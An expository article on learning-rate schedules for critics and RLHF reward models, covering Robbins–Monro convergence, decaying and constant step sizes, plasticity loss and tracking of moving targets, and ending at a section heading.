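# Decaying step sizes and the gradual freezing of learned critics and reward models

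## Step sizes, critics and reward models

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. Many such programs also contain learned components that judge this behaviour. Each new observation corrects these components slightly, by an amount that depends on a number called the step size, or learning rate. Engineers commonly shrink the step size as training goes on, so the components settle and eventually barely change. The rest of the system then has a steady target to train against, but that target retains any mistakes the components still had when they settled.

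The policy is the part of the system that chooses actions. A commuter's policy might be to take the ring road when it rains and the bridge otherwise. Training makes actions that score well more likely and actions that score badly less likely. In the systems discussed here, much of the score comes from a critic or a reward model rather than directly from the world.

A critic is a learned estimate of the future reward to expect from a situation or an action. The commuter's guess, at any point on the road, of how many minutes remain is a simple example. The commuter corrects that guess using the minutes that actually pass and the better-informed guesses made later in the trip.

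A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour when nobody can write down a rule for the score. For example, a canteen could ask diners to taste soups in pairs and name the better one, then fit a scoring formula to their answers. The cook could then tune recipes against the formula without calling the diners back. Developers of language models do much the same with pairs of answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that developers train it on human preferences. Those preferences, or sometimes demonstrations of good behaviour, are the only data that correct it.

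A critic gets corrections as the agent acts, but a reward model gets none until someone collects new judgements and trains it on them. For example, if a canteen rates its soup with a formula that overrates salt, the cook can oversalt the soup for a year without the formula changing.

### The update rule

Nearly everything in this subject is a variation on one line:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × error

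The error is the difference between the value the observation indicates and the previous estimate. Suppose the commuter initially estimates that the trip home takes 30 minutes, and the next four trips take 38, 44, 36 and 42 minutes. Here are the corrections with a constant step size of ½ and with a step size of 1/n on the nth trip.

| Trip | Actual time | Estimate, step size ½ | Estimate, step size 1/n |
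|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 30 + ½ × 8 = 34 | 30 + 1 × 8 = 38 |
| 2 | 44 | 34 + ½ × 10 = 39 | 38 + ½ × 6 = 41 |
| 3 | 36 | 39 + ½ × (−3) = 37.5 | 41 + ⅓ × (−5) = 39.33 |
| 4 | 42 | 37.5 + ½ × 4.5 = 39.75 | 39.33 + ¼ × 2.67 = 40 |

The 1/n column ends at exactly 40, the plain average of the four trips, because a step size of 1/n always computes the average, one observation at a time. The constant step size gives recent trips more weight. The two estimates hardly differ after four trips, but after four hundred, one more slow trip would move the constant-step estimate halfway toward that trip's time and the average only about 1/400 of the way.

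For a critic, the error in the update rule usually takes the form of the temporal-difference error:

δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

Here Sₜ is the situation at time t, V(Sₜ) is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come from there, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that arrives on the next step, and Sₜ₊₁ is the situation that follows. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. The first two terms are a revised estimate, made one step later using the reward that actually arrived, and δₜ is this revised estimate minus the original. The update adds α × δₜ to V(Sₜ), where α is the step size.

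The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* uses the example of a drive home, with minutes as the reward and γ set to 1. A driver leaving the highway expects 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a truck, the driver expects another 10. The temporal-difference error is 10 + 10 − 15 = 5 minutes, and a step size of ½ raises the highway-exit estimate from 15 to 17.5. The drive from the highway exit took 23 minutes, so a method that waits for the final outcome would have an error of 8 and raise the estimate by 4. According to the chapter, 4 minutes is probably too large a revision, since the truck was probably bad luck. Limiting the effect of such chance events is the usual reason for a small step size. The temporal-difference target also includes the critic's own later estimate, so a mistake in one estimate affects the estimates that precede it.

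For a reward model the raw material is a comparison. Take a prompt x, an answer a that a person preferred and an answer b that the person rejected. The model gives each a score, r(x,a) and r(x,b). The standard formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns the scores into a probability that a wins:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. As Lambert points out, only the difference matters: adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Training lowers the comparison loss,

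loss = −log σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)),

which is small when the preferred answer already scores well above the other and large when the order is wrong. The link to the update rule is short. Differentiate the loss with respect to the score difference, and the push towards a larger difference comes out as 1 − σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), the probability that the model had given to the wrong outcome. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, the push is 0.12; if it trails by 2 points, the push is 0.88. The step size multiplies that push. In a neural network the same thing happens to millions of adjustable numbers (the weights) at once, each moving in proportion to its effect on the loss.

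### Hard freezes and decay

One of the two ways engineers stop a component from learning is a hard freeze, which ends all updates at a chosen moment. Reward models are usually frozen this way. Developers fit the model to the comparisons, most commonly in a single pass to avoid overfitting, and then train policies against it without updating it further. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, for example, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) took a published reward model from the Skywork family and trained a small Llama language model against it for 600 steps, updating only the policy. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) describes modern deep learning systems in general as suited to settings in which training occurs "once and then never again".

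Decay lowers the step size over time by a schedule fixed in advance. The schedule sets no explicit point at which learning stops, and a training log will show updates until the end, but the late ones may change the model very little. Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*. They trained a language model of 210 million parameters at a constant step size, lowered the step size to zero over the last fifth of training, and then measured how well the model predicted each batch of text it had trained on. Before the decay, the model did best on the most recent batches. After it, that advantage had faded for the last batches, because the model had trained on them with a step size close to zero and learned almost nothing from them.

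The remaining step sum, the total of all step sizes still to come, is a better measure of how close a decaying component is to frozen than the current step size, since a thousand small steps may add up to a large one. If an estimate is wrong and every later observation points to the right value, a step of size α removes the fraction α of the remaining error. The share of the error that survives many steps is therefore the product (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃) and so on. For small steps that product is close to e⁻ˢ, where S is the remaining step sum. With S = 3, about 5% of the error survives. With S = 0.1, about 90% survives, and the steps cannot remove more than a tenth of the error however that total is divided among them, because no step removes more than its own fraction of the original error. A million further observations whose step sizes total 0.1 move the estimate about as far as ten observations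 with the same total.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, use the same running total of step sizes, which they call "intrinsic time", to analyze a form of regression with very many adjustable numbers. In their formula for the expected loss, the effect of random noise from an early step fades as a power of the intrinsic time that has passed since, more slowly than the exponential decay in the one-number case. The number of steps does not enter separately. The formula also shows the reason to accept a shrinking remainder. Each step adds noise in proportion to the square of its size, so smaller steps add less noise, though they also remove less of the old error.

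The table gives the common schedules, where N is the planned number of steps and α₀ is the highest step size. The last column, calculated from the formulas, gives the share of the sum of all step sizes that remains after 90% of a 10,000-step run.

| Schedule | Step size at step n | Share of step sum left at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, for comparison | α₀ | 10% |
| 1/n | 1/n | about 1.1% |
| Power decay | n⁻ᵖ | about 5% for p = ½ |
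| Linear to zero | α₀(1 − n/N) | 1% |
| Cosine | ½α₀(1 + cos(πn/N)) | about 0.16% |
| Constant, then a short decay | α₀ until the last D steps, then α₀(N − n)/D | about 2.8% if D is a fifth of N |

The 1/n and power schedules are used mainly in theory, and go back to the convergence conditions that Robbins and Monro published in 1951. They have no set end, so a run that continues past step 10,000 keeps adding to the step sum. The other decaying schedules have an end set in advance. Developers of large models mostly use cosine decay or a constant step size followed by a short decay, usually after a brief warm-up in which the step size climbs from zero. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives a slightly more general cosine formula with a minimum step size, which developers often set to zero. Under cosine decay, less than 0.2% of the step sum remains when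 a tenth of the data is still to come.

### Drift and plasticity

This matters mainly because an estimate can settle on the wrong value and because the right value can change. Drift is change over time in the quantity that a component is learning to estimate. Roadworks on the bridge cause drift in the commuter's travel times. A critic's target drifts whenever the policy changes, since the expected reward from a situation depends on what the policy will do there. Tracking means following a drifting quantity with a step size that does not go to zero.

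Independently of the step-size schedule, a component can also stop learning because it loses plasticity, which is a trained network's ability to learn from new data. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) measure plasticity by training a copy of the network on a new task for a fixed number of steps and recording the fraction of the initial loss removed. They also cite earlier work suggesting that, in a widely used method that trains a policy and a critic together, the critic's plasticity matters more than the policy's.

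Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn. It differs from forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge but can still acquire new, and it can occur without step-size decay. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on eight languages in rotation, holding the step size constant after a warm-up at the start of each language. At the end of each rotation, they measured how efficiently a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese, which the rotation left out. All their models, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually got worse at it. Because the step size did not decay, the cause had to lie in the networks. A critic can therefore stop learning for at least two reasons, a decayed step size or a loss of plasticity, and a larger step size is the obvious remedy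 only for the first.

### The running example

The sections that follow keep returning to one deliberately tiny reward model. Its only adjustable part is a single number w, which records how much the model values long answers: each extra unit of length adds w to the score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, w = +1 means that when two answers differ only by one unit of length, the longer one has a 73% chance of winning. With w = −1 the chance is 27%. The model has learned +1. The right value is −1, because the people it serves prefer brevity. Each correction follows the update rule:

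new w = old w + α × (−1 − old w)

The first correction takes w from 1 to 0.8 if α is 0.1, and to 0.998 if α is 0.001. If the remaining step sizes sum to only 0.1, w can never get below 0.8, and a policy trained on the model will keep earning reward for padding. The example gives the model the exact error each time and leaves out the randomness of real human comparisons, so it makes every schedule look better than it would in practice.

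Real reward models have something like w. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's "linear reliance" on a feature such as length as that feature's coefficient in the best straight-line approximation to the model's scores. The coefficient depends on which prompts and answers are used to calculate it, so a single number is still a simplification. The sign can also be wrong in practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual explanation for a preference for length, which is that a longer answer holds more information and so is more likely to contain what the human judge wanted. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing wrong answers with correct ones in both a concise and a padded version. All five showed a length bias. An older model favoured padding. Several newer ones,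 whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, favoured concise answers and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. The value of −1 in the running example is an assumption, and the arithmetic would be the same with the signs reversed.

### Four positions

Researchers have defended four ways to set the step size. The first shrinks it to zero, so that the estimate converges to the right value instead of fluctuating around it. The second keeps it constant, because the environment changes and a learner that has stopped updating cannot track it. The third uses a fixed rule to compute it from recent errors, so that a component learns slowly while its predictions hold and faster when they fail. The fourth learns the step size itself, using a second process that adjusts it to reduce future error.

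The disagreement is partly about how long a late correction takes under each schedule, which can be calculated, and partly about whether the learning target changes. When a critic stops improving, the cause may be the schedule or a loss of plasticity in the network. The cause affects whether reopening a settled component, by raising its step size so that it can change again, restores its ability to learn. A reward model's scores define the policy's objective, so someone must also decide who may reopen the model, and no schedule can settle that question.

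## The case for letting the step size shrink to zero

The oldest of these positions comes from a problem in statistics. A researcher can set a dose, or some other level x, and observe a response. The response is random, but its average, M(x), rises with x. The researcher wants the level θ at which the average response equals a chosen value c, but does not know M and sees it only through noise. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, proposed trying a level, observing the response y, and moving to

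xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + αₙ(c − yₙ)

One of their examples is a test in which each specimen either responds to a dose or does not. To find the dose at which half the specimens respond, the researcher sets c to ½. With step sizes of 1/n and a first guess of 10, a response on the first trial lowers the dose to 9.5, and a failure to respond on the second raises it to 9.75. The researcher needs no formula for how responses depend on the dose.

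Training a model has the same form. *Fast Compute for ML Optimization* (2026) describes this procedure and stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, as one algorithm seen from two perspectives: gradient descent looks for the point where the average slope of the loss is zero. The tiny reward model with the single weight w fits too, once real comparisons replace the exact error. Take pairs of answers that differ by one unit of length. The longer one wins 27% of the time, and the comparison loss gives the update

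new w = old w + α × (y − σ(w)),

where y is 1 if the longer answer wins and 0 if it loses. The average push is 0.27 − σ(w), which is zero only at w = −1. No single comparison gives a push of zero, though. At exactly the right value, w still gets a push of +0.73 or −0.27 every time, so it can only come to rest if the step size shrinks.

### The two conditions

The step sizes must shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. In their usual modern form, the Robbins–Monro conditions are

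α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

The first guarantees enough total movement to reach the answer. *Stochastic approximation* (2025), a set of lecture notes from IIT Madras, explains that if the size of each push is limited and the step sizes have a finite sum, the estimate can never move more than a certain distance from its starting point, and the answer may lie farther away. With step sizes of 0.1/n², for example, 84% of the original error is never removed, even if every step uses the exact error, so w starts at +1 and settles near 0.69.

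The second condition, that the squared step sizes have a finite sum, limits the noise. Each update adds noise whose variance scales with the square of the step size, so the variance still to come after step n scales with the tail of that sum, which shrinks to zero as n grows. With a constant step size, each new observation adds as much noise as the last, so the estimate never converges.

Power schedules n⁻ᵖ meet both conditions when ½ < p ≤ 1. The second condition is stricter than necessary. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, points to newer proof methods that cover p ≤ ½. The first condition is necessary if the starting guess may be far off.

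It also means that such a schedule never strictly freezes. The sum of 1/n grows very slowly, to about 9.8 after 10,000 steps and 14.4 after a million, but it has no upper limit. At every point the remaining steps still have an infinite sum, so the estimate can recover from any error, although this may take extremely long if the schedule is badly scaled. Cosine and linear schedules that end at zero lack this property, so they need a different justification, which two papers from 2026 provide.

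### Why convergence follows

Robbins and Monro's proof tracks dₙ, the average squared distance between the estimate and the answer. Expanding the square in the update rule gives

dₙ₊₁ = dₙ − 2αₙpₙ + αₙ²eₙ

Here pₙ measures the average pull towards θ. It is never negative, because M lies below c on one side of θ and above c on the other. eₙ is the average squared size of the push, and it stays below a fixed bound.

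When we add up these changes over all steps, the noise terms αₙ²eₙ have a finite total, by the second condition. The pull terms must have a finite total too, since otherwise the squared distance would eventually turn negative. So dₙ approaches a limit. If that limit were above zero, the estimate would stay a certain distance from the answer on average, and the pull would stay strong enough for its total to be infinite, by the first condition. The limit must therefore be zero. The full proof needs some extra care because the pull may weaken far from the answer. Robbins and Monro showed this for bounded responses and called their restrictions severe. Later mathematicians relaxed them and proved convergence with probability one.

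Another way to understand the result is to compare the update to a differential equation, an approach that, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Ljung pioneered and Kushner and co-workers developed. Replacing each noisy push with its average h(x) turns the update into Euler's method for solving dx/dt = h(x), with αₙ as the length of the nth time step. In the exact-error version of the running example, h(w) = −1 − w, and the solution starting from +1 is w(t) = −1 + 2e⁻ᵗ. The time t is the sum of the step sizes so far, so under the first condition it grows without bound. As the steps shrink, each unit of time contains more observations, so the noise averages out and the estimate follows the solution more and more closely.

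Liu, Chen and Zhang (2024) stress in *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* that before proving the estimates converge, one must prove that they stay bounded, which is generally the difficult part. If they do stay bounded, the estimates converge to a set of points that solutions of the differential equation never leave. We can predict a single limit only if the equation has a single resting point that attracts every solution.

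### Why 1/n is the best schedule for a fixed target

Many schedules meet the two conditions, but 1/n is the best for averaging observations of a fixed quantity. Suppose each observation equals the target plus independent noise of variance σ². Without prior knowledge, the estimate should be a weighted average of the observations, with weights that sum to 1. Its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when all the weights are equal. A step size of 1/n computes this equally weighted average, which has a variance of σ²/n.

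A Bayesian argument reaches almost the same schedule and shows what it depends on. The Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy observations, keeps a running variance P that measures how uncertain the current estimate is. *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities*, a study of how people choose, uses the version for a target that does not move:

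step size = P/(P + σ²), new P = P − step size × P

The second formula simplifies to 1/(new P) = 1/P + 1/σ², so every observation adds the same amount, 1/σ², to the reciprocal of the variance. If P₀ is the variance before any data, then after n − 1 observations 1/P = 1/P₀ + (n − 1)/σ². Putting this into the first formula gives the step size for the nth observation:

αₙ = 1/(n + σ²/P₀)

The extra term, noise variance divided by prior variance, is the number of observations the first guess is worth. Suppose the commuter's first guess of 30 minutes is worth two trips. The step sizes are then ⅓, ¼, ⅕ and ⅙, and after the four trips of 38, 44, 36 and 42 minutes the estimate is 36.67, the average of those trips and two imaginary 30-minute trips. If the commuter has no confidence in the first guess, the extra term is zero and the estimate is the plain average of the four trips, 40 minutes.

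The formula for αₙ doesn't depend on the observations, so if the bridge closes and every trip takes an hour, the step sizes keep shrinking exactly as before. The full Kalman filter allows for movement by adding a drift variance to P before each observation. In *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents*, which fits the filter to human learners, this drift variance determines the long-run step size. Any drift variance above zero keeps P, and therefore the step size, above zero. The Bayesian step size shrinks to zero only because whoever wrote the model assumed that the target never moves. Where that assumption is true, keeping the step size larger would waste data.

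### Convergence of critics

A critic is a harder case because its target includes its own later estimates. The classic result concerns critics that estimate value as a weighted sum of features. The commuter's features might be the distance left and whether it is raining. After each step, the update changes each weight by α × δ × its feature's value, where δ is the temporal-difference error.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* that the weights converge with probability one to a single limit. The proof requires the situations to form a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next situation depend only on the current one, and the chain must settle into steady long-run frequencies. No feature may be a combination of the others. The step sizes must satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, never increase, and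 be chosen before the run starts, so they cannot be computed from errors during the run. The remaining technical conditions hold automatically when the number of situations is finite.

The proof works because the average update always points towards the limit. Errors in the critic's own later estimates feed back into the target, but the discount factor γ shrinks them. The limit can still be inaccurate. In the simplest version of the algorithm, its error can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that any weights could achieve with the same features, or ten times for γ = 0.9. Shrinking the step size to zero removes the sampling noise but does not reduce that error.

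The theorem covers only one Markov chain, and therefore one policy, because changing the policy changes the chain. Theory for two components that learn at different speeds extends the result by keeping the policy nearly constant while the critic converges. A few critics avoid the problem. Q-learning, for example, estimates the value of each action assuming that every later action will be the best available, so its target stays the same when the agent's behaviour changes.

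Zhang proved convergence for both methods in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, partly because published proofs in this field have contained serious mistakes. The theorems assume step sizes of 1/(t + 2)ᵖ with p between ⅔ and 1, a finite number of situations, and data from a fixed policy. Zhang expects that handling a policy that changes during learning would require major changes to the framework, even for Q-learning.

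### Schedules with a planned end

These results apply to infinitely long runs. Guarantees for finite runs often required the engineer to know quantities that are hard to measure, such as ω and the mixing time. ω is small when some combination of features is close to zero across the data. The mixing time is roughly how long it takes for the chain's state to stop depending on where it started.

Li, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Parameter-Free Temporal Difference Learning*, do without most of this by using an exponential schedule for a run of T updates:

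αₜ = α₀ × (1/T)^(t/T)

With T = 10,000, the step size halves about every 750 updates and ends at a ten-thousandth of its initial value. After 90% of the run, only about 0.015% of the sum of the step sizes remains, a tenth of the share that cosine decay leaves. The total is about α₀T/ln T, which grows with T, so a longer planned run can remove more of the initial error. This growth serves the same purpose as the first Robbins–Monro condition.

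Li and colleagues show that if every observation is an independent draw from the chain's long-run distribution, the effect of the starting weights fades almost exponentially in T, while the squared error due to noise falls roughly as 1/T. The engineer doesn't need to know ω or the mixing time. The guarantee applies to the final weights, whereas earlier methods with comparable guarantees averaged the weights over many updates, which practitioners of temporal-difference learning rarely do.

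The result is weaker for the realistic case of data from one continuous run. Setting the standard algorithm's first step size still requires knowing ω. A modified version that also pulls the weights slightly towards zero removes this requirement, but its error bound grows exponentially with the mixing time. The researchers suspect that this growth comes from their proof rather than from the algorithm. All of these results assume a fixed policy, and T has to be known at the start.

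Linear decay to zero, which is closer to what developers of large models use, now has some theory as well. Bonnerjee, Lou and Wu (2026), in *Sharp Asymptotic Theory for Q-Learning with LD2Z Learning Rate and Its Generalization*, show that Q-learning with this schedule still converges as the planned run gets longer, and that the effect of its starting point shrinks exponentially fast, as it would with a constant step size. They present this as the best of both worlds, which is a little generous, because their bound on the remaining noise falls as n^(−1/4) for linear decay, while the corresponding bound for power schedules falls as n^(−p/2), which is faster for every p between ½ and 1. The proven advantage of linear decay over power schedules is that it removes the effect of a bad start more quickly.

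In practice, all these schedules are sensitive to the first step size. If it is too large, the critic may diverge, and if it is too small, the critic learns very slowly. Kim, Toulis and Laber (2025), in *Stabilizing Temporal Difference Learning via Implicit Stochastic Recursion*, reduce this sensitivity by putting the new weights on both sides of the update equation, which automatically damps large steps. For schedules proportional to n⁻ᵖ with p between ½ and 1, their error bounds hold for any initial step size if the algorithm also keeps the weights within a fixed radius.

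### What a settled target does for the policy

The gain in precision is easy to calculate. Let a single observation have variance 1. After 10,000 observations a running average has variance 1/10,000. With a constant step size α, the variance V settles where the noise added by each step balances the noise that the step removes:

V = (1 − α)²V + α², so V = α/(2 − α)

For α = 0.01 this is about 1/200, fifty times the variance of the running average. The running average reaches a variance of 1/200 after 200 observations, and from then on only the average improves.

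If single trips vary by 10 minutes, the constant step size leaves an error of about 43 seconds and the running average one of 6 seconds, a difference that hardly matters to a commuter. It matters more when a policy trains on the estimates, because training favours actions that score well, including those that do so by accident. Suppose 100 actions are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest estimate will then be too high by about 2.5 standard deviations of that error. This is 0.18 standard deviations of a single observation with the constant step size and 0.025 with the running average. Evidence from agents that play Atari games also suggests that deep networks need a falling effective step size.

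The obvious alternative is to keep the step size large and train the policy on the average of all past estimates. *Fast Compute for ML Optimization* credits Polyak and Juditsky with showing that such averaging achieves the best possible rate of convergence. But the nth estimate moves the average by only 1/n of the gap between them, so the policy's target still settles much as it would with a shrinking step size.

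A settled reward model also gives the policy a stationary problem, in which the same answer gets the same score throughout training. Policy training also works by small, noisy corrections, and the arguments above apply to it only if its target is fixed. Stable scores also make progress measurable. Only score differences count in the Bradley–Terry formula, so while a reward model is still learning, all its scores could drift up by a point without its accuracy changing. A developer who saw the policy's average score rise by a point could not tell whether the answers had improved.

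A settled reward model is also easier to audit. Testers can check it for known faults, such as the length biases that Fein and colleagues found, and the results stay valid throughout policy training. If the model keeps changing, its faults may change too. Other researchers can also repeat an experiment with exactly the same scoring.

A hard freeze provides the same stability, but decaying the step size first gives a better model to freeze. Stopping a component that has been learning at a constant step size preserves whatever random fluctuation it had at that moment. With decay, the fluctuations have mostly averaged out by the time learning stops.

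### Conditions for the argument to hold

These results all assume a fixed target. Robbins and Monro look for the root of one unchanging function, the Bayesian formula sets the drift variance to zero, and the theorem on critics covers one policy in one environment. If the target moves, the second condition hurts the learner because it forces the step size to zero regardless of the data.

The data must also represent the situations in which the component will be used. Unrepresentative data usually produce a precise estimate of the wrong quantity, but they can also make a critic diverge. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that if an engineer samples situations with any frequencies other than the chain's own long-run frequencies, temporal-difference learning diverges for some chains and features. No step-size schedule that meets the Robbins–Monro conditions rules this out. They also constructed a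 nonlinear critic that diverges even with the right frequencies, though they called the example somewhat contrived and left open whether ordinary neural networks could behave this way. The convergence theorem therefore does not directly cover the deep critics now in use.

Finally, Robbins and Monro assume a unique root. A neural network's loss usually has many stationary points, and a shrinking step size may settle the network at a poor one. Even a unique root can be a poor answer if the people who supply the comparisons disagree. Suppose half of them prefer brevity, with w = −1, and half prefer length, with w = +1. They choose the longer answer 50% of the time overall, and the estimate converges to w = 0, with all the guarantees above. The reward model then treats length as irrelevant, even though everyone who supplied the data cares about it.

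## The case for a step size that never vanishes

The guarantees for a vanishing step size all assume that the learner has a fixed answer to settle on. Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher at the University of Alberta, and several colleagues doubt that most learners do. They start from the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much bigger than any learner that no learner can hold the right answer to everything. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that an agent too small to hold the best fixed solution should instead track, by continually updating an approximate one.

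*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), a research programme from Sutton's group, adopts a design rule called temporal uniformity. The agent's algorithms run the same way at every moment, with no special training period, which rules out any step-size schedule that depends on elapsed time. The plan describes the rule as partly a self-imposed discipline that narrows the range of designs, and it allows exceptions.

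Lewandowski and colleagues also construct a setting in which any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the agent's objective in their experiments is the reduction in prediction error that continued learning brings, so stopping is bad by construction. An older, simpler experiment shows the benefit of continued learning without building it into the objective.

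### Tracking when nothing changes

A moving target is the obvious reason to track, but Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007), in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, argued that tracking can beat convergence even when the environment never changes. Their first example has twenty squares, ten black in a row and ten white in a row. An agent wanders at random between neighbouring squares and sometimes looks at the colour beneath it. Wherever it is, it predicts that the probability of seeing black is σ(w), where w is its only adjustable number. After each look, it updates w as the tiny reward model does after a real comparison, with black counting as a win for the longer answer.

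Half of all looks show black in the long run, so with a vanishing step size, w converges to 0 and the prediction to 50%. No other fixed value of w does better. But the agent spends long stretches in one colour, so the last look predicts the next one well. Koop's thesis, *Investigating Experience* (2008), gives the average loss of the converged solution as 0.69. When the agent looked on 80% of its steps, a step size of 8 cut the loss to 0.10. When it looked less often, the best step size was 4, which gave a loss of 0.24 for looks on half the steps and 0.45 for looks on a fifth.

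A step size of 8 is much larger than the values used so far, but it is reasonable here because it scales the change in w, and σ flattens the effect on the prediction. If w is 3, the agent gives black a 95% chance. Seeing white once moves w to about −4.6, and the prediction drops to 1%. Even larger step sizes did worse than the converged solution, because they drove w to such extremes that the agent had to see the new colour many times to bring it back.

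The best value of w changes even though the world does not, because the agent has to use one weight for all twenty squares. An agent that could tell the squares apart and had a weight for each could converge and predict perfectly. The result therefore depends on the learner having too few weights for its problem or observing too little of it.

The second example compares two programs that play Go on a 5×5 board. Both evaluate positions by adding up learned weights for small patterns of stones. The converging program trained on 250,000 games against itself and then played with fixed weights. The tracking program began each game with random weights and, before every move, played 10,000 practice games against itself from the current position. Its total training never exceeded its opponent's. Koop reports that the tracking program won 62.5% of 200 games when the patterns covered single points,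 and 86.5% when they covered areas up to 3×3. As Black, which moves first and can always win on this board with perfect play, it won between 82% and 93% of its games.

For example, in one of Koop's positions, only the corner move saves Black's stones. The tracking program learns to play there from practice games that start at this position, whereas the converging program has learned that a stone in the centre is usually worth more than one in the corner.

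The Go result is evidence against a hard freeze, because both programs had the same kinds of weights and the one that kept adjusting them won. It is weak evidence about step sizes themselves, because the tracking program also trained on better practice games, which all started from the position it had to play.

### Why a critic's target moves

Tracking also helps a critic because its target changes whenever training changes the policy. Suppose the commuter has always taken the bridge, and the critic has correctly learned that the trip takes 40 minutes from the office door. If the policy then switches to the ring road, which takes 25 minutes, the correct estimate drops to 25, even though neither road has become faster or slower. *Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2009) concludes more generally that methods that alternate between evaluating and improving a policy should track their targets,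 because those targets move even in a stationary environment.

The convergence theorems still hold, because the target stops moving if the policy settles. But the policy changes most while it is still improving, which is also when an accurate critic matters most.

A running average tracks a steadily moving target poorly. Suppose a target rises by 0.01 at every step, and each observation equals the target plus independent noise of variance 1. After 10,000 steps, the running average is about 50 below the target because it weights all observations equally, however old. With a constant step size of 0.058, the learner's estimate is about 0.17 below the target.

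### Choosing the step size for a moving target

That 0.058 comes from Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, an analysis of how closely a constant step size can follow a target. At each step t there is a map Fₜ that turns an estimate into a better one, and the target is the one value that Fₜ leaves unchanged. For a critic with a single situation, F(x) is the average reward plus γx. The learner observes Fₜ(xₜ) with noise and updates

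xₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)xₜ + α(Fₜ(xₜ) + noise)

This is the usual update rule, with Fₜ(xₜ) + noise − xₜ as the error. Each map Fₜ is affine (a linear function plus a constant) and shrinks the distance between any two estimates by at least a fraction κ. The value of κ is 1 if the learner observes the target directly and 1 − γ for the one-situation critic.

Three more quantities matter. The noise has an average square of at most σ². The factor τ is 1 if the noise is independent from step to step and larger if errors persist. W is the sum of the squared changes in the target from each step to the next. If the first estimate is a distance d from the first target, the expected squared errors over T steps add up to at most

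d²/(ακ) + ατσ²T/(κ(2 − ακ)) + W/(α²κ²)

Each update removes at least the fraction ακ of the current error, which explains the form of all three terms. The initial error fades quickly, so its term, d²/(ακ), doesn't grow with the length of the run, T. The noise term grows with T because every observation adds fresh noise. With κ, τ and σ² all equal to 1, it comes to α/(2 − α) per step, which is the variance that remains in the estimate when a constant step size is used on a fixed target. If the target moves by m at each step, the estimate's lag grows until it reaches m/(ακ), where each update removes as much error as the movement adds. Squaring this lag and summing over the run gives the last term, W/(α²κ²).

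A discount factor near 1 makes a critic correct its errors more slowly. With γ = 0.99, κ = 1 − γ = 0.01, so a step size of 0.1 removes only 0.1% of the one-situation critic's error per update.

A larger step size reduces lag and increases noise. Khodadadian assumes an exact first estimate, simplifies the noise term slightly, and finds the step size that minimises the sum:

α = (2W/(κτσ²T))^(1/3)

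The formula applies when the step size it gives is at most 1. It then guarantees a total error below 2(τσ²T)^(2/3) × W^(1/3)/κ^(4/3). Because the step size grows with the cube root of W, an eightfold increase in W only doubles it.

In the example above, κ = τ = σ² = 1 and T = 10,000. A drift of 0.01 per step gives W = 10,000 × 0.0001, or about 1. The balancing step size is the cube root of 0.0002, about 0.058. At that step size, the noise term in the bound totals about 300 and the lag term about 290. The average squared error is about 0.06 per step, so the typical error is about 0.24.

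Suppose the target stays still except for one jump of size 1. W is again 1, so the balancing step size and the bound are the same as before, even though the drifting target travels 100 units in total and this one travels only 1. W differs between sudden and gradual movement reliably only when the total distance is equal. If the target instead drifted that 1 unit evenly over the whole run, W would be 0.0001 and the balancing step size would be 0.0027.

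The two cases share a bound because it has to cover the worst path with a given W, and steady drift in one direction is close to the worst. Under steady drift, lag adds about 290 to the total. After a jump, the error shrinks by almost 6% per step, so lag adds only about 9. With a step size of 0.058, the learner then incurs 300 units of noise while avoiding very little lag. A step size of 0.01 would reduce the total from about 310 to about 100. An engineer who knows only W can't rule out steady drift and has to prepare for it. One who knew when the jump would come could do better than any constant step size, which is part of the appeal of methods that find the step size from the data.

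### How good a constant step size can be

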